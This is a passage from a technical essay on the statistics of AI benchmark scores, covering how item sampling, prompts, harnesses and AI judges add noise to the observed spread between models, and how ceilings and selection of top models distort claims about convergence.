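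Dependence between questions can cause a much larger error. Reading-comprehension benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss all of them. Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, which treat groups of related questions as independent of each other but allow scores within a group to be correlated. For Anthropic models on DROP, a benchmark of 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one, so the noise variance was about nine times as large. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test.

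### Noise that the models share

The binomial formula describes the error in a single model's score. It usually overstates how much noise adds to the spread between models' scores, because an easy batch of questions raises all the scores without changing the distances between them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends comparing models in pairs, because subtracting one model's result from another's on the same item cancels the noise they share.

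The same subtraction gives the noise in the spread. For a list of M scores, half the average squared difference between two of its members equals the variance, provided that the variance divides the sum of squares by M − 1 instead of M. This is the usual convention when the models stand for a larger group, and the formulas below follow it. Let Var[A − B] be the variance, from question to question, of the difference between the answers of models A and B. The noise variance of the gap between their scores is then Var[A − B]/n, and

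noise in the spread = average of Var[A − B] over all pairs / (2n).

If each model were tested on its own random set of questions, Var[A − B] would be about 2p(1 − p) for two models of similar accuracy, and the noise in the spread would equal the binomial figure. When the models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, Var[A − B] is smaller.

With the full table of results, an analyst can get the same quantity from a two-way analysis of variance, which works on the whole table at once:

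1. Multiply the variance of the observed scores by n. This is the *model mean square*.
2. For each cell, take the result, subtract the model's average and the question's average, and add back the overall average. What remains is the part of the result that neither the model's general strength nor the question's general difficulty explains.
3. Square these remainders, add them up and divide by (M − 1)(n − 1). This is the *residual mean square*.
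4. Subtract the residual mean square from the model mean square and divide by n.

In one line,

estimated true variance = (model mean square − residual mean square) / n.

The model mean square divided by n is the observed variance, so the residual mean square divided by n is the noise in the spread. A table of three models and four questions is far too small for real use, but it is convenient for checking the arithmetic:

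| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The scores have a variance of 0.0625, so the model mean square is 0.25. The squared remainders add up to 0.833, and dividing by 2 × 3 gives a residual mean square of 0.139. The noise in the spread is therefore 0.035, and the estimated true variance is 0.028. The binomial formula gives a noise of 0.069, more than the entire observed variance, because it counts differences in question difficulty as noise even though the same questions are harder for all three models.

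The residual mean square is exactly half the average Var[A − B], if the analyst also uses n − 1 when estimating those variances, so the formula remains correct when some models have noisier scores than others. But like the binomial formula, it assumes that the questions are independent.

### The link to KR-20

Test designers have used this calculation for decades in the form of a reliability coefficient. *Reliability* is the true variance divided by the observed variance, which here becomes

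reliability = (model mean square − residual mean square) / model mean square.

*Does Self-Objectification Entail an Opposition Between Appearance and Competence?*, a study of a psychological questionnaire, gives this ratio with people in place of models and notes that it equals Cronbach's alpha, the most common reliability coefficient. For right-or-wrong answers, alpha is the same as the older Kuder–Richardson formula 20, or KR-20. If q is the share of models that answer a particular question correctly,

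KR-20 = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of q(1 − q) over the questions / variance of the number of correct answers).

In this version, both variances have M as the divisor. In the small table, q(1 − q) is 2/9 for each of the two middle questions and zero for the others, so the sum is 4/9. The models' totals of 1, 2 and 3 have a variance of 2/3. Dividing 4/9 by this variance gives 2/3, so KR-20 is 4/3 × (1 − 2/3), or 0.44. The ratio of mean squares is also 0.44.

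When a benchmark's developers publish KR-20 or alpha but not the full table, multiplying the observed variance by the coefficient estimates the true variance among the models they tested. The coefficient doesn't apply to other groups of models, because reliability depends on how much the models differ as well as on the test. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports alphas from 0.76 to 0.96 for a values questionnaire answered by language models. A more uniform set of models would produce lower alphas on the same questionnaire, even if the noise were no larger.

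KR-20 also describes the group and gives little information about any single member. *A Comparison of Classical and Modern Measures of Internal Consistency* points out that KR-20's error variance is that of an average respondent and is too large for respondents with very high or very low scores. An analyst estimating the spread of a group needs the average error variance.

### How much of the noise cancels?

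Wang measured Var[A − B] for more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, using millions of answers. The method, *all-pairs comparison*, takes every model's question-level results on a benchmark and computes the variance of the difference for each pair. Some results came from leaderboards with one answer per question, such as the one for SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks). On MATH500, Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, enough to separate prediction noise from item-sampling noise.

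On most benchmarks, the total followed a simple rule for models close in accuracy:

Var[A − B] ≈ p(1 − p).

This is half of what two models would show on separate questions. Putting it into the formula for the spread gives

noise in the spread ≈ p(1 − p)/(2n),

or half the binomial figure. An analyst who has only the scores and the number of questions can use this as an approximation.

Wang explains the rule with a model in which most questions are either easy or hard for AI systems at a given level. In this model, x follows a U-shaped beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. Half of p(1 − p) is then variance between questions, and half is prediction variance. Wang assumes that two AI systems with the same accuracy have the same x on every question, so differences in difficulty cancel when one system's results are subtracted from the other's. Their prediction variances add up to p(1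 − p).

The halving is an empirical regularity and could easily have been different. If x were uniform between 0 and 1, two thirds of the binomial noise would remain in the spread even if two models had identical values of x. If their values of x had a correlation of 0.5, 83% would remain. Miller uses this last case to plan a benchmark of 198 questions. He calculates that a comparison would detect a gap of 13.2 points 80% of the time with one answer per question, and a gap of 7.5 points with ten. Both gaps are slightly too large because Miller puts the variance of the difference in x at 1/9. A correlation of 0.5 makes it 1/12, which reduces the gaps to 12.9 and 6.8 points.

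Wang's rule also has exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, models that score near chance have noise closer to the independent case, so little of it cancels. Wang also found outliers on SWE-bench Verified, where one entry had applied a fixed filter to another's answers instead of drawing new ones. All the data come from tests of correctness, and the analysis does not adjust for groups of related questions.

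Wang plots only pairs of models whose accuracies lie within five standard errors of each other, which is a further limit when the results are applied to a whole group of models. At 70% accuracy on 198 questions, five standard errors are about 16 points. If the true scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly three quarters of the pairs fall inside this range. Pairs further apart can have a larger Var[A − B], because the stronger model must answer many questions correctly that the weaker one misses. The two-way formula includes those pairs as they are, and is the better choice when question-level results are available.

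Wang also finds that prediction noise usually exceeds item-sampling noise in these comparisons. On MATH500, the item-sampling standard error of the gap between two models was typically less than half the prediction standard error. Item sampling therefore made up less than a fifth of the noise variance, and averaging many answers could remove the rest. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, pairing and averaging together lowered the standard error of a typical gap from 6 points to between 1 and 2. In the most extreme case, which compared two training runs from the same starting checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, the item-sampling error was about a sixth of the prediction error. Item-sampling noise should be larger when comparing models from different developers, because they have less in common and differ more in which questions are hard for them.

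### An example with 198 and 30 questions

Suppose a group of models has a mean true score of 70% and a true standard deviation of 10 points, so the true variance is 0.01. If p is a model's true score, the average of p(1 − p) over the group is 0.70 − (0.49 + 0.01) = 0.20, which is slightly below 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 because the models' true scores differ. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* describes a 198-question test of graduate-level science, and many small evaluations have about 30 questions.

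| Questions | Noise in the spread | Noise variance | Observed standard deviation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | binomial | 0.0010 | 10.5 points | 0.91 |
| 198 | half the binomial | 0.0005 | 10.2 points | 0.95 |
| 30 | binomial | 0.0067 | 12.9 points | 0.60 |
| 30 | half the binomial | 0.0033 | 11.5 points | 0.75 |

With 198 questions, noise barely changes the standard deviation under either formula. With 30, it adds 1.5 to 2.9 points, so the choice of formula matters. If the true noise variance is half the binomial value but the analyst assumes the full value, the analyst attributes half of the observed variance of 0.0133 to noise and estimates the true standard deviation at 8.2 points instead of 10.

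The high reliability on 198 questions depends on the models differing widely in capability. Questions about convergence tend to concern more closely matched groups, such as the leading models. If such a group had a true standard deviation of only 3 points around the same mean, the observed standard deviation on 198 questions would be 3.8 points, even with the halved noise, and the reliability would be 0.63. On 30 questions, the observed standard deviation would be 6.6 points and the reliability about 0.2.

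### Prompts, harnesses and judges

Changing the prompt's wording, the harness or the grader can also change a score. Whether that change counts as noise depends on the claim. If the claim is about one exact setup, an analyst can treat the setup's effects as part of the true score. A claim about capability in general should hold across reasonable setups, so the true score is an average over them and the variation between setups is error.

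Only some of this error affects the spread. If a prompt raises every model's score by 2 points, the distances between the models stay the same. The spread changes when a prompt helps some models more than others, which statisticians call a model-by-prompt interaction. Published variance components often describe the error in an overall average, which includes error shared by all the models, so an analyst cannot simply add them to the noise in the spread.

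In Messing's results, average MMLU accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and the prompt terms made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the output limit cut off many responses. Scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share of the variance to 70%. A single badly formed prompt could therefore have produced most of the variance, although wording mattered little among the well-formed ones.

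On AILuminate, a safety benchmark where AI models grade the responses, differences between three judges made up 43.8% of the variance. Disagreement between judges over particular items added 16.7%, and prompt wording alone added less than 0.5%. The judges' large share may mostly reflect differences in strictness, which would cancel if one judge graded every model. Judges favoring particular models would alter the spread, but Messing's decomposition has no term for this.

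Anand measured this part directly, with about 350,000 judgments of answers to open-ended questions. The study gives the error in comparisons between models as a sum of terms. The model-by-question term shrinks as the number of questions grows, but the model-by-judge term shrinks only with more judges. Under a single judge, reliability therefore has a ceiling that extra questions cannot raise:

| Question set | Ceiling with six current judges | Ceiling with all nine judges |
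|---|---|---|
| Anand's screened questions | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The larger panel adds a deliberately weak judge, an older model and a copy of one of the six that ran through another provider. On MT-Bench, even with current judges and unlimited questions, a single judge's leanings toward particular models would account for about a fifth of the observed variance. These figures are for judges that score one answer at a time from 0 to 5. When Anand asked judges to choose the better of two answers, the ceiling rose to 0.99, although that test had only 11 models. The judges also favored the first answer they saw. A model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second.

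The two-way formula cannot detect a judge's bias if that judge graded the whole table. A judge who favors one model raises that model's scores across all the questions, and the formula counts the increase as part of the model's true score. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a related problem with KR-20. On one set of responses, the coefficient was 0.5223 for an AI judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for reference verdicts with no scoring errors, so it gave almost no information about the judge's accuracy. A noise estimate from one judge, prompt and harness is best treated as a lower limit for any claim meant to hold across setups.

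Harnesses can add as much noise as the questions do. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Messing estimated the model-by-harness standard deviation at 3.5 points, a variance of 0.0012. If the models in the 198-question example were equally sensitive to the harness, the total noise variance would rise from 0.0005 to 0.0017, and the observed standard deviation from 10.2 to 10.8 points. Averaging each model's scores across several harnesses would reduce this extra noise, but adding questions would not.

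### Signal and noise during training

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the same terms for different quantities. It examines which benchmarks help developers choose training data from small experiments. It defines a benchmark's *signal* as the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the mean score. Its *noise* is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few training checkpoints, also divided by the mean. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise predicted fairly well how often small models ranked training datasets in the same order as larger ones, with a correlation of 0.79.

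The signal is the largest gap between observed scores, so it includes noise. Suppose 25 models have identical true scores and their observed scores vary normally, by as much as one model's scores vary between checkpoints. The largest gap would then average about 3.9 standard deviations, giving a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3.9. For models with a billion parameters, Heineman and colleagues report ratios of 1.2 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and 11.8 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. By this rough standard, the GSM8K scores are no evidence that the models differ. Unlike a variance, the largest gap also tends to grow as more models are compared.

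Their noise measure leaves out item-sampling noise, since every checkpoint answers the same questions. It also includes some change in the true score, because the weights change between checkpoints, and an analyst of finished models would not call that noise. Heineman and colleagues name BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, as a benchmark with little statistical noise but large swings between checkpoints. Those swings make it harder for a developer to judge a dataset from one training run. The residual mean square is more suitable for estimating the spread of a group of released models, because their weights are fixed.

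## How far the estimate can miss, and which claims it supports

The size of the noise limits how far the maximal-variance estimate can be from the truth, as long as two conditions hold. The true distribution must belong to the admissible set, and it must be a mean-preserving contraction of the observed scores. Then

true variance ≤ estimated variance ≤ observed variance.

The true distribution is one of the candidates, and the estimate is the candidate with the largest variance, so the estimated variance is at least the true variance. The estimate is also a contraction of the observed scores, so its variance can't exceed theirs. For the scores 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, with at most two distinct values allowed, the true variance is 0.0100, the estimated variance is 0.0133 and the observed variance is 0.0200.

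The observed variance exceeds the true variance by the noise variance, so the estimate can be too high by at most that amount and can't be too low. But the true variance may be zero, because a constant at the mean is below every distribution with that mean in convex order (*An ordering for the strength of functional dependence*, 2025).

### The worst case at each level of reliability

The estimate is furthest from the true spread when it removes no noise. It then equals the observed standard deviation, which overstates the true standard deviation by a fraction of 1/√reliability − 1.

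| Reliability | Largest overstatement of the standard deviation | Largest overstatement of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 0.90 | 5.4% | 11% |
| 0.80 | 12% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 29% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 41% | 100% |

For the widely spread group, reliability was at least 0.91 on 198 questions, so the observed standard deviation is less than 5% too high. On 30 questions, reliability was between 0.60 and 0.75, so the observed standard deviation is 15% to 29% too high. For the closely matched group on 30 questions, the observed standard deviation was 6.6 points and the true one was 3. The inequality allows any estimate between those two values.

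Which row of the table applies depends on the group of models as well as the test. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, used an AI judge for several of its metrics. It tested the judge's consistency by having it score each metric ten times on 200 samples per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. These widths are small compared with the full range of the models' scores, but similar to the typical gap between neighbors in the ranking. The same noise could therefore put the full set of models in a row near the top of the table and a few neighboring models in a row near the bottom.

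Published error bars tend to make reliability look too high. Messing reports that no benchmark separates out the variance due to prompts, temperature and their interactions. Anand found that when a single AI judge scores the answers, reliability has a ceiling that more data can't raise, so beyond some point a longer test no longer reduces the worst case.

### A bound on the whole distribution

Hiew and colleagues also limit how far the estimated distribution as a whole can be from the true one. They use the Wasserstein distance, the root of the smallest average squared distance between paired values, and prove under the same two conditions that

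distance(estimate, true) ≤ √(Var(observed) − Var(true)) + distance(observed, true).

The proof goes from the estimate to the observed scores, then from the observed scores to the truth:

1. The estimate has a self-consistent pairing with the observed scores, and the average squared distance in that pairing is Var(observed) − Var(estimate).
2. The estimated variance is at least the true variance, so this is no larger than Var(observed) − Var(true). Its square root gives the first term.
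3. The second term is the distance from the observed scores to the truth. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from the estimate to the truth can't exceed the sum.

Neither term is larger than the standard deviation of the noise. The first equals it, because Var(observed) − Var(true) is the noise variance. The second is at most that large, because pairing each model's true score with its own observed score gives an average squared distance equal to the noise variance, and the best pairing's average can't be larger. The estimate is therefore at most two noise standard deviations from the truth. In the four-score example, the noise standard deviation is 0.1, so the bound is 0.2. Both of the best two-value solutions are 0.1 from the truth.

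The theorem implies that the estimate approaches the truth as the noise shrinks. The raw scores do too, and their guarantee is tighter, since they are at most one noise standard deviation from the truth. On small tests, the theorem's bound can also be too loose to rule out that the estimate is worse than giving every model the group's mean score. In the 30-question example, the noise standard deviation was 5.8 or 8.2 points, depending on how much noise the models share, so the bound is 11.5 or 16.3 points. Giving every model the mean score would put the distribution only 10 points from the truth, because the true standard deviation is 10.

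### Does maximizing the variance add information?

If the noise is uncorrelated with the true scores, the observed variance is already an upper bound on the true variance, with no need for an admissible set or optimization. The maximal-variance estimate improves on this bound only when it gives a tighter one, and any tightening comes from the admissible set.

Suppose half the models have a true score of −1 and half have 1, on an unbounded scale, and the noise is normal with a variance of 1. The observed variance is then 2. If the analyst allows at most two true values, the best cut is at zero. The observed scores above zero average 1.17 and those below average −1.17, so the estimated variance is 1.36. The method removed 0.64 of the noise variance only because the analyst correctly assumed that there were two values.

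The same assumption gives similar answers for two very different groups with the same observed variance:

| True scores | True variance | Noise variance | Observed variance | Two-value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at −1, half at 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.36 |
| All equal | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.27 |
| Normal curve | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.27 |

The last two groups have identical observed distributions, so no method could distinguish them from the scores alone. In the second row, the admissible set is correct, and the estimate is a valid but useless upper bound. In the third row, the true scores take more than two values, and the estimate is below the true variance.

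A wrong admissible set can be just as misleading with a short list. If the scores 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 contained no noise, their true variance would be 0.02. An analyst who assumed two values of equal weight would report 0.01 and attribute half of the real variation to noise. When the admissible set is wrong, the estimate still can't exceed the observed variance, but it may fall below the true variance.

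An analyst can correct for a set of values that is only roughly right, but the resulting bound may be no tighter than the observed variance. Suppose the true scores are normally distributed and the analyst approximates them with five values. By Max's figures, the best five-value summary of a normal curve keeps 92% of its variance. That summary is a contraction of the true scores, which are a contraction of the observed scores, so it is one of the candidates. The estimate must therefore be at least 92% of the true variance, and dividing it by 0.92 gives a safe upper bound. But if the noise is normal too, so are the observed scores, and the estimate is 92% of their variance. Dividing by 0.92 then returns the observed variance.

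I would report the observed spread as the upper bound unless there is outside evidence for the admissible set, such as a record of which entries are copies of the same model. The observed spread is not an upper bound, however, if score ceilings or grading errors have narrowed it.

### What the bound permits at a threshold

An upper bound on spread can support the claim that a group of models is close together, but not the claim that they differ. If the bound is 3 points, the true standard deviation is no more than 3 points.

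Convex order also limits the average excess over any threshold, which can't be larger for the true scores than for the observed scores. It doesn't limit the share of models above the threshold. In the four-score example, with a threshold of 0.75:

| Scores | Share above 0.75 | Average excess over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| True | one half | 0.0250 |
| Observed | one quarter | 0.0375 |
| Estimate with values 0.5 and 0.767 | three quarters | 0.0125 |
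| Estimate with values 0.633 and 0.9 | one quarter | 0.0375 |

The observed scores give a valid upper limit on the average excess, but the first estimate doesn't. Its excess is half the true figure, even though its admissible set is correct and its variance is larger than the true variance. This can happen because the estimate and the true distribution are both contractions of the observed scores, but neither has to be a contraction of the other.

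The average excess over 0.5 indirectly limits the share of models with a true score of 0.75 or more. Each such model exceeds 0.5 by at least 0.25. The observed scores have an average excess of 0.2, so the true scores have an average excess of at most 0.2, and at most 0.2/0.25, or 80%, of the models can reach 0.75. The share can be that high, since placing 80% of the models at 0.75 and 20% at 0.5 gives a contraction of the observed scores. Placing every model at 0.7 also gives a contraction, with no models at or above 0.75. Convex order alone therefore allows any share from 0 to 80%, a range too wide to help a regulator count the models above a threshold.

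Exact convex order does exclude true scores outside the observed range. *The Csiszár order for ranking the importance of input random variables* (2026) proves that, given equal means and the excess condition, the average of a convex function over the true scores is at most its average over the observed scores, even if the function takes infinite values. One such function is zero between the lowest and highest observed scores and infinite everywhere else. Its average over the observed scores is zero, so its average over the true scores must also be zero, and no true score can lie outside that range. In a small group of models, the order may not hold exactly, and the best model's true score could lie above the range if the model scored below its true level by chance.

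### Falling bounds and rising spread

Upper bounds at two dates don't reveal whether the spread grew or shrank between them. Suppose the observed standard deviation falls from 12 points to 11, while the standard deviation of the noise falls from 6 to 2. The true standard deviations are

√(12² − 6²) = 10.4 and √(11² − 2²) = 10.8.

The models have moved slightly apart. Both observed figures are correct upper bounds, but reading their fall as convergence would be a mistake.

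Denoising with a fixed number of values would have the same problem. If the observed scores are roughly normal, the two-value estimate is about 80% of the observed standard deviation at both dates, so the estimate falls from 9.6 to 8.8. Both estimates are also below the true figures, because a normal distribution takes more than two values.

To show that the models converged, an analyst needs a lower bound on the true spread at the earlier date and an upper bound at the later one. In this example, the measured noise implies an earlier true spread of 10.4. If the later observed standard deviation had been 9, the models would have converged however much noise the later test contained. This approach needs only one good noise measurement, but the later observed spread must fall below the earlier true spread.

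### Groups with few models

The calculations so far assume the observed distribution comes from an unlimited number of models. With M models and roughly normal scores, the standard error of the observed standard deviation is about 1/√(2(M − 1)) of its value, or 16% for 20 models. If the figures of 12 and 11 points each came from 20 models, their standard errors would be about 1.9 and 1.8 points, so a fall of one point could easily be due to chance.

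Many benchmarks have fewer models than this. Of the 14 leaderboards that *SOTA or Luck?* examined, three had 7 models, which gives a standard error of about 29%, and another three had 12 or 14, which gives about 20%. The largest, AlpacaEval 2, had 208 models, which gives a standard error of 5%.

This error from sampling models matters when the models stand for a larger population. If the claim is only about these particular models, their true spread is a fixed number and the error doesn't arise. But with few models, the noise will be somewhat correlated with the true scores by chance. If it tends to raise weak models' scores and lower strong models' scores, the observed spread can be smaller than the true spread. In the 30-question example, with 20 models and half the binomial noise, I calculate that this would happen in about 12% of runs if the noise is normal. The inequality holds for averages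 over many runs, but a single run can violate it.

### A shift that all the models share

Exact convex order requires equal means, and in practice the means almost never match. *Sampling of probability measures in the convex order by Wasserstein projection* points out that samples from two distributions in convex order need not have the same average. On benchmarks, the means also differ because all the models answer the same questions, so a hard batch lowers every score. In the 30-question example, if half the binomial noise is shared, the shared part has a standard deviation of about 6 points.

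A shift shared by all the scores doesn't affect their spread, but it can change how far they exceed a threshold. If a hard batch lowers each of the four observed scores by 0.06, their average excess over 0.75 falls from 0.0375 to 0.0225. The true excess is 0.0250, so the observed excess is no longer an upper limit on it.

Because exact convex order breaks so easily, it is more useful to measure how badly it fails than to test whether it holds. In *Statistical Inference of Convex Order by Wasserstein Projection*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) measure the failure as the Wasserstein distance from the first distribution (here, the true scores) to the nearest contraction of the second (the observed scores). They prove that if both distributions change slightly, this distance changes by no more than the sum of the distances they moved. The largest amount by which any convex function's average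 is higher for the true scores than for the observed scores would be a poor measure, because multiplying the function by a constant multiplies the difference too, making the measure infinite for even the slightest failure.

If the true distribution is within a distance d of some contraction of the observed scores, the true standard deviation is at most the observed standard deviation plus d, so a small departure from a contraction raises the upper bound only slightly. Calculating d requires the true scores, although scores from a much longer test could be used instead.

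### The top five models

Many convergence claims, such as Stanford HAI's comparison of the top four models on the Arena, concern the leading models. Choosing models by their observed scores breaks self-consistency, because a model is more likely to reach the top when noise raises its score.

*SOTA or Luck?* measures how far top leaderboard scores exceed true scores, using a simulation where the true scores are known. It fits a statistical model to SWE-bench Verified results, with a separate ability for each AI model and the same task difficulties for all of them, and then generates 100 artificial leaderboards. On average, the scores in first to fifth place were too high by 1.41, 0.80, 0.66, 0.98 and 0.96 percentage points. The mean observed score of the top five is therefore almost a point above their mean true score, and convex order fails.

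"The top five" can also mean either the five models with the highest measured scores or the five with the highest true scores, and noise can make these groups differ. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) studies the general problem of choosing the most promising options from noisy estimates. It treats the chosen set as random and targets the true values of the options chosen, which corresponds to the first group. A claim about the spread of the leaders should specify which group it covers.

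Selection can also make the observed spread smaller than the true spread. Suppose a very large group of models has normally distributed observed scores with a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.80, and the noise is also normal. Among the top 5% by observed score, the observed standard deviation is 3.7 points, but the true one is 5.0. Selection removes every observed score below a cutoff, but some true scores below it remain because a model with a modest true score can get in through luck. If the same models took a second test of the same kind, the standard deviation of their scores would be about 6.7 points. An analyst who used 3.7 as an upper bound on the true standard deviation would think the leaders were closer together than they are.

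The observed spread can be smaller than the true spread even on tests with little noise. In this normal-distribution setting, that happens whenever the selected group's observed variance is below r/(1 + r) of the full group's, where r is the reliability. For a reliability of 0.95, the threshold is 49%. The top 5% fall well below it, with only about 14% of the full group's variance.

Research on people has found related problems. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* reports simulations where selecting people directly on the score had the largest effect on measured reliability, and could make it much too low. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* notes that people selected for extreme scores usually score less extremely on a retest, and that score differences within a narrow range may be only measurement error. In the example above,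 observed scores account for 80% of the variance in true scores across the whole group but only 36% among the top 5%. A reliability figure for a full leaderboard therefore shouldn't be applied to its top models alone.

Stanford HAI also reports that as little as 3 percentage points separate the top 15 models on benchmarks of tax, mortgage, finance and legal work. On a test with 500 questions and 80% accuracy, 15 models with identical true scores would typically span more than 4 points, even if half the binomial noise variance cancels. A span of 3 points is therefore weak evidence that the models differ. It also doesn't limit how much they differ, because the models were selected by score.

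One remedy is to choose the models with some of the questions and measure their spread with the rest. The luck that put a model at the top on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the observed spread on the second set can again serve as an upper bound, apart from chance variation in small groups. Splitting the questions in half doubles the noise variance, however. *SOTA or Luck?* splits benchmarks this way to test its own correction for selection. Across the 14 benchmarks, the size of the average gap between the winner's scores on the two halves was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. The correction doesn't replace the split for measuring spread, because it adjusts the score at each rank but leaves the noise in the differences between models.

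An analyst can avoid the problem by choosing the group on some basis other than the scores, such as taking the newest model from each of ten named developers. The questions then don't need to be split.

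## Ceilings and compressed scales

A 100% ceiling on scores breaks convex order when the analyst is estimating *latent ability*, meaning capability on an unbounded scale that an S-shaped curve links to accuracy. The observed spread can then be far below the true spread. The ceiling doesn't cause this problem when the analyst is estimating true accuracy.

### Accuracy near 100%

Suppose a model with a true score of 0.98 takes a 50-question test. Luck can add at most 0.02 to its score but can subtract much more. But it gets a perfect score 36% of the time and falls below 0.98 only 26% of the time. The small gains balance the larger losses, so its expected score is still 0.98. A model with a true score of 1 always scores 1. Sampling noise therefore averages zero at every true score, and the observed variance remains an upper bound on the variance of true accuracy.

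This bound is also tight near the ceiling, because the binomial noise variance p(1 − p)/n falls from 0.25/n at 50% accuracy to 0.0475/n at 95%. If a long test puts ten models between 97% and 98%, their true accuracies on questions of that kind are close. This reasoning doesn't apply to a ceiling below 100%, which wrong answer keys can cause, because the errors behind it don't average out to zero.

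### Equal steps in ability

The usual choice of S-shaped curve is the logistic curve. With θ for ability and p for accuracy,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

| Ability | Accuracy | Gain from one unit less | Local slope, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points | 0.105 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points | 0.045 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points | 0.018 |

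The local slope is the accuracy gained per unit of ability for a very small step. At 95% accuracy it is 0.0475, about a fifth of its value at 50%. The standard deviation of the noise falls less, to 44% of its value at 50%, so detecting the same small difference in ability takes about five times as many questions at 95% as at 50%.

Suppose that half the models in a group have an ability of 0 and half have 1. The standard deviation of their true accuracies is 11.6 points. A year later, half have an ability of 3 and half have 4. The standard deviation of ability is still 0.5, but that of accuracy has fallen to 1.5 points. If the later abilities were 2.5 and 4.5 instead, the gap in ability would have doubled while the gap in accuracy fell from 23.1 points to 6.5. An analyst could then correctly report that accuracies had converged but would be wrong to infer that abilities had.

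The maximal-variance estimate can't correct this, since its variance never exceeds that of the observed scores. Changing the units doesn't help either. Accuracy rises by 0.25 per unit of ability at 50% accuracy, so multiplying accuracies by 4 makes one unit of score equal to one unit of ability there. For five models with abilities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the standard deviation of ability is 1.41. Their rescaled true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.71, which binomial noise from 198 questions would raise to 0.72, so the supposed upper bound is about half the true figure. A larger multiplier could correct the standard deviation for these five models, but it would exaggerate the differences in a group near 50%.

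The logistic curve is itself an assumption. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree means the same increase in temperature. We could relabel the best model's ability from 4 to 10 and bend the curve to match without changing any accuracy. So a claim about the spread of ability, unlike one about the spread of accuracy, has to specify the curve that defines the units.

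### The logit and perfect scores

The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), reverses the logistic curve, so it converts a true accuracy exactly into an ability. But the analyst has only observed scores, and the logit distorts their noise.

A model with a true accuracy of 0.95 has an ability of 2.94 on the logit scale. On a 30-question test, the logit of its score is 3.37 with one wrong answer, 2.64 with two and 2.20 with three. Each further mistake lowers the logit by less than the one before, so errors that average to zero in accuracy don't average to zero in the logit. The model answers every question correctly 21% of the time, and the logit is then infinite, which makes the average logit infinite too.

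Leaving out perfect scores makes the average too low, at 2.82, and removes the models that did best. A common alternative adds half a right answer and half a wrong answer to each total. This works quite well at a true accuracy of 0.95, where the average becomes 2.89. But a perfect score then has a logit of 4.11, which puts a ceiling back on the scale because no model can get a higher estimate. A model with a true accuracy of 0.99 has an ability of 4.60, but its estimated ability averages about 3.80.

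Longer tests reduce the problem. With 198 questions and a true accuracy of 95%, perfect scores almost never occur and the average logit is only about 0.05 too high. At 99%, 14% of scores are still perfect. The noise also grows toward the top, because the standard deviation of the logit is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)) for n questions and true accuracy p. On 198 questions, that is 0.14 at 50% accuracy and 0.33 at 95%. Logit differences between leading models may then be mostly noise, even though the transformation seems to have restored the distances between them.

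*Item response theory* fits an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question to the individual answers, so the scores don't need to be transformed. But a model that answers every question correctly has no finite best estimate of ability, because a higher ability always fits its answers better. The analyst then has to assume something about the distribution of ability or find harder questions.

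### Measuring saturation

Evaluators call a benchmark *saturated* when it no longer separates the best models. Under the more exact definition in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the top models' scores must be statistically alike and close to the highest level any model appears able to reach. If the scores are alike but may still be far from that level, the paper calls the benchmark *stagnated*.

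Their saturation index uses the highest score, the fifth-highest score and the number of questions, n. They calculate it as follows:

1. Estimate the noise variance of each of the two scores, s, as s(1 − s)/√n.
2. Add the two variances and take the square root to get a standard error for the gap.
3. Divide the gap by this standard error to get R.
4. Calculate the index as exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

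In the first step, the binomial formula would divide by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n instead, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and dividing by n would give the largest ones very small standard errors and low saturation. But a very large test can have very little sampling noise, and the square root is usually too severe even when questions depend on each other. On DROP, a reading test where related questions multiplied the noise variance by about nine, the 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,070 independent ones, whereas using the square root is equivalent to counting them as 98.

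The choice changes the results a great deal. Suppose the best model scores 95% on 500 questions and the fifth scores 92%:

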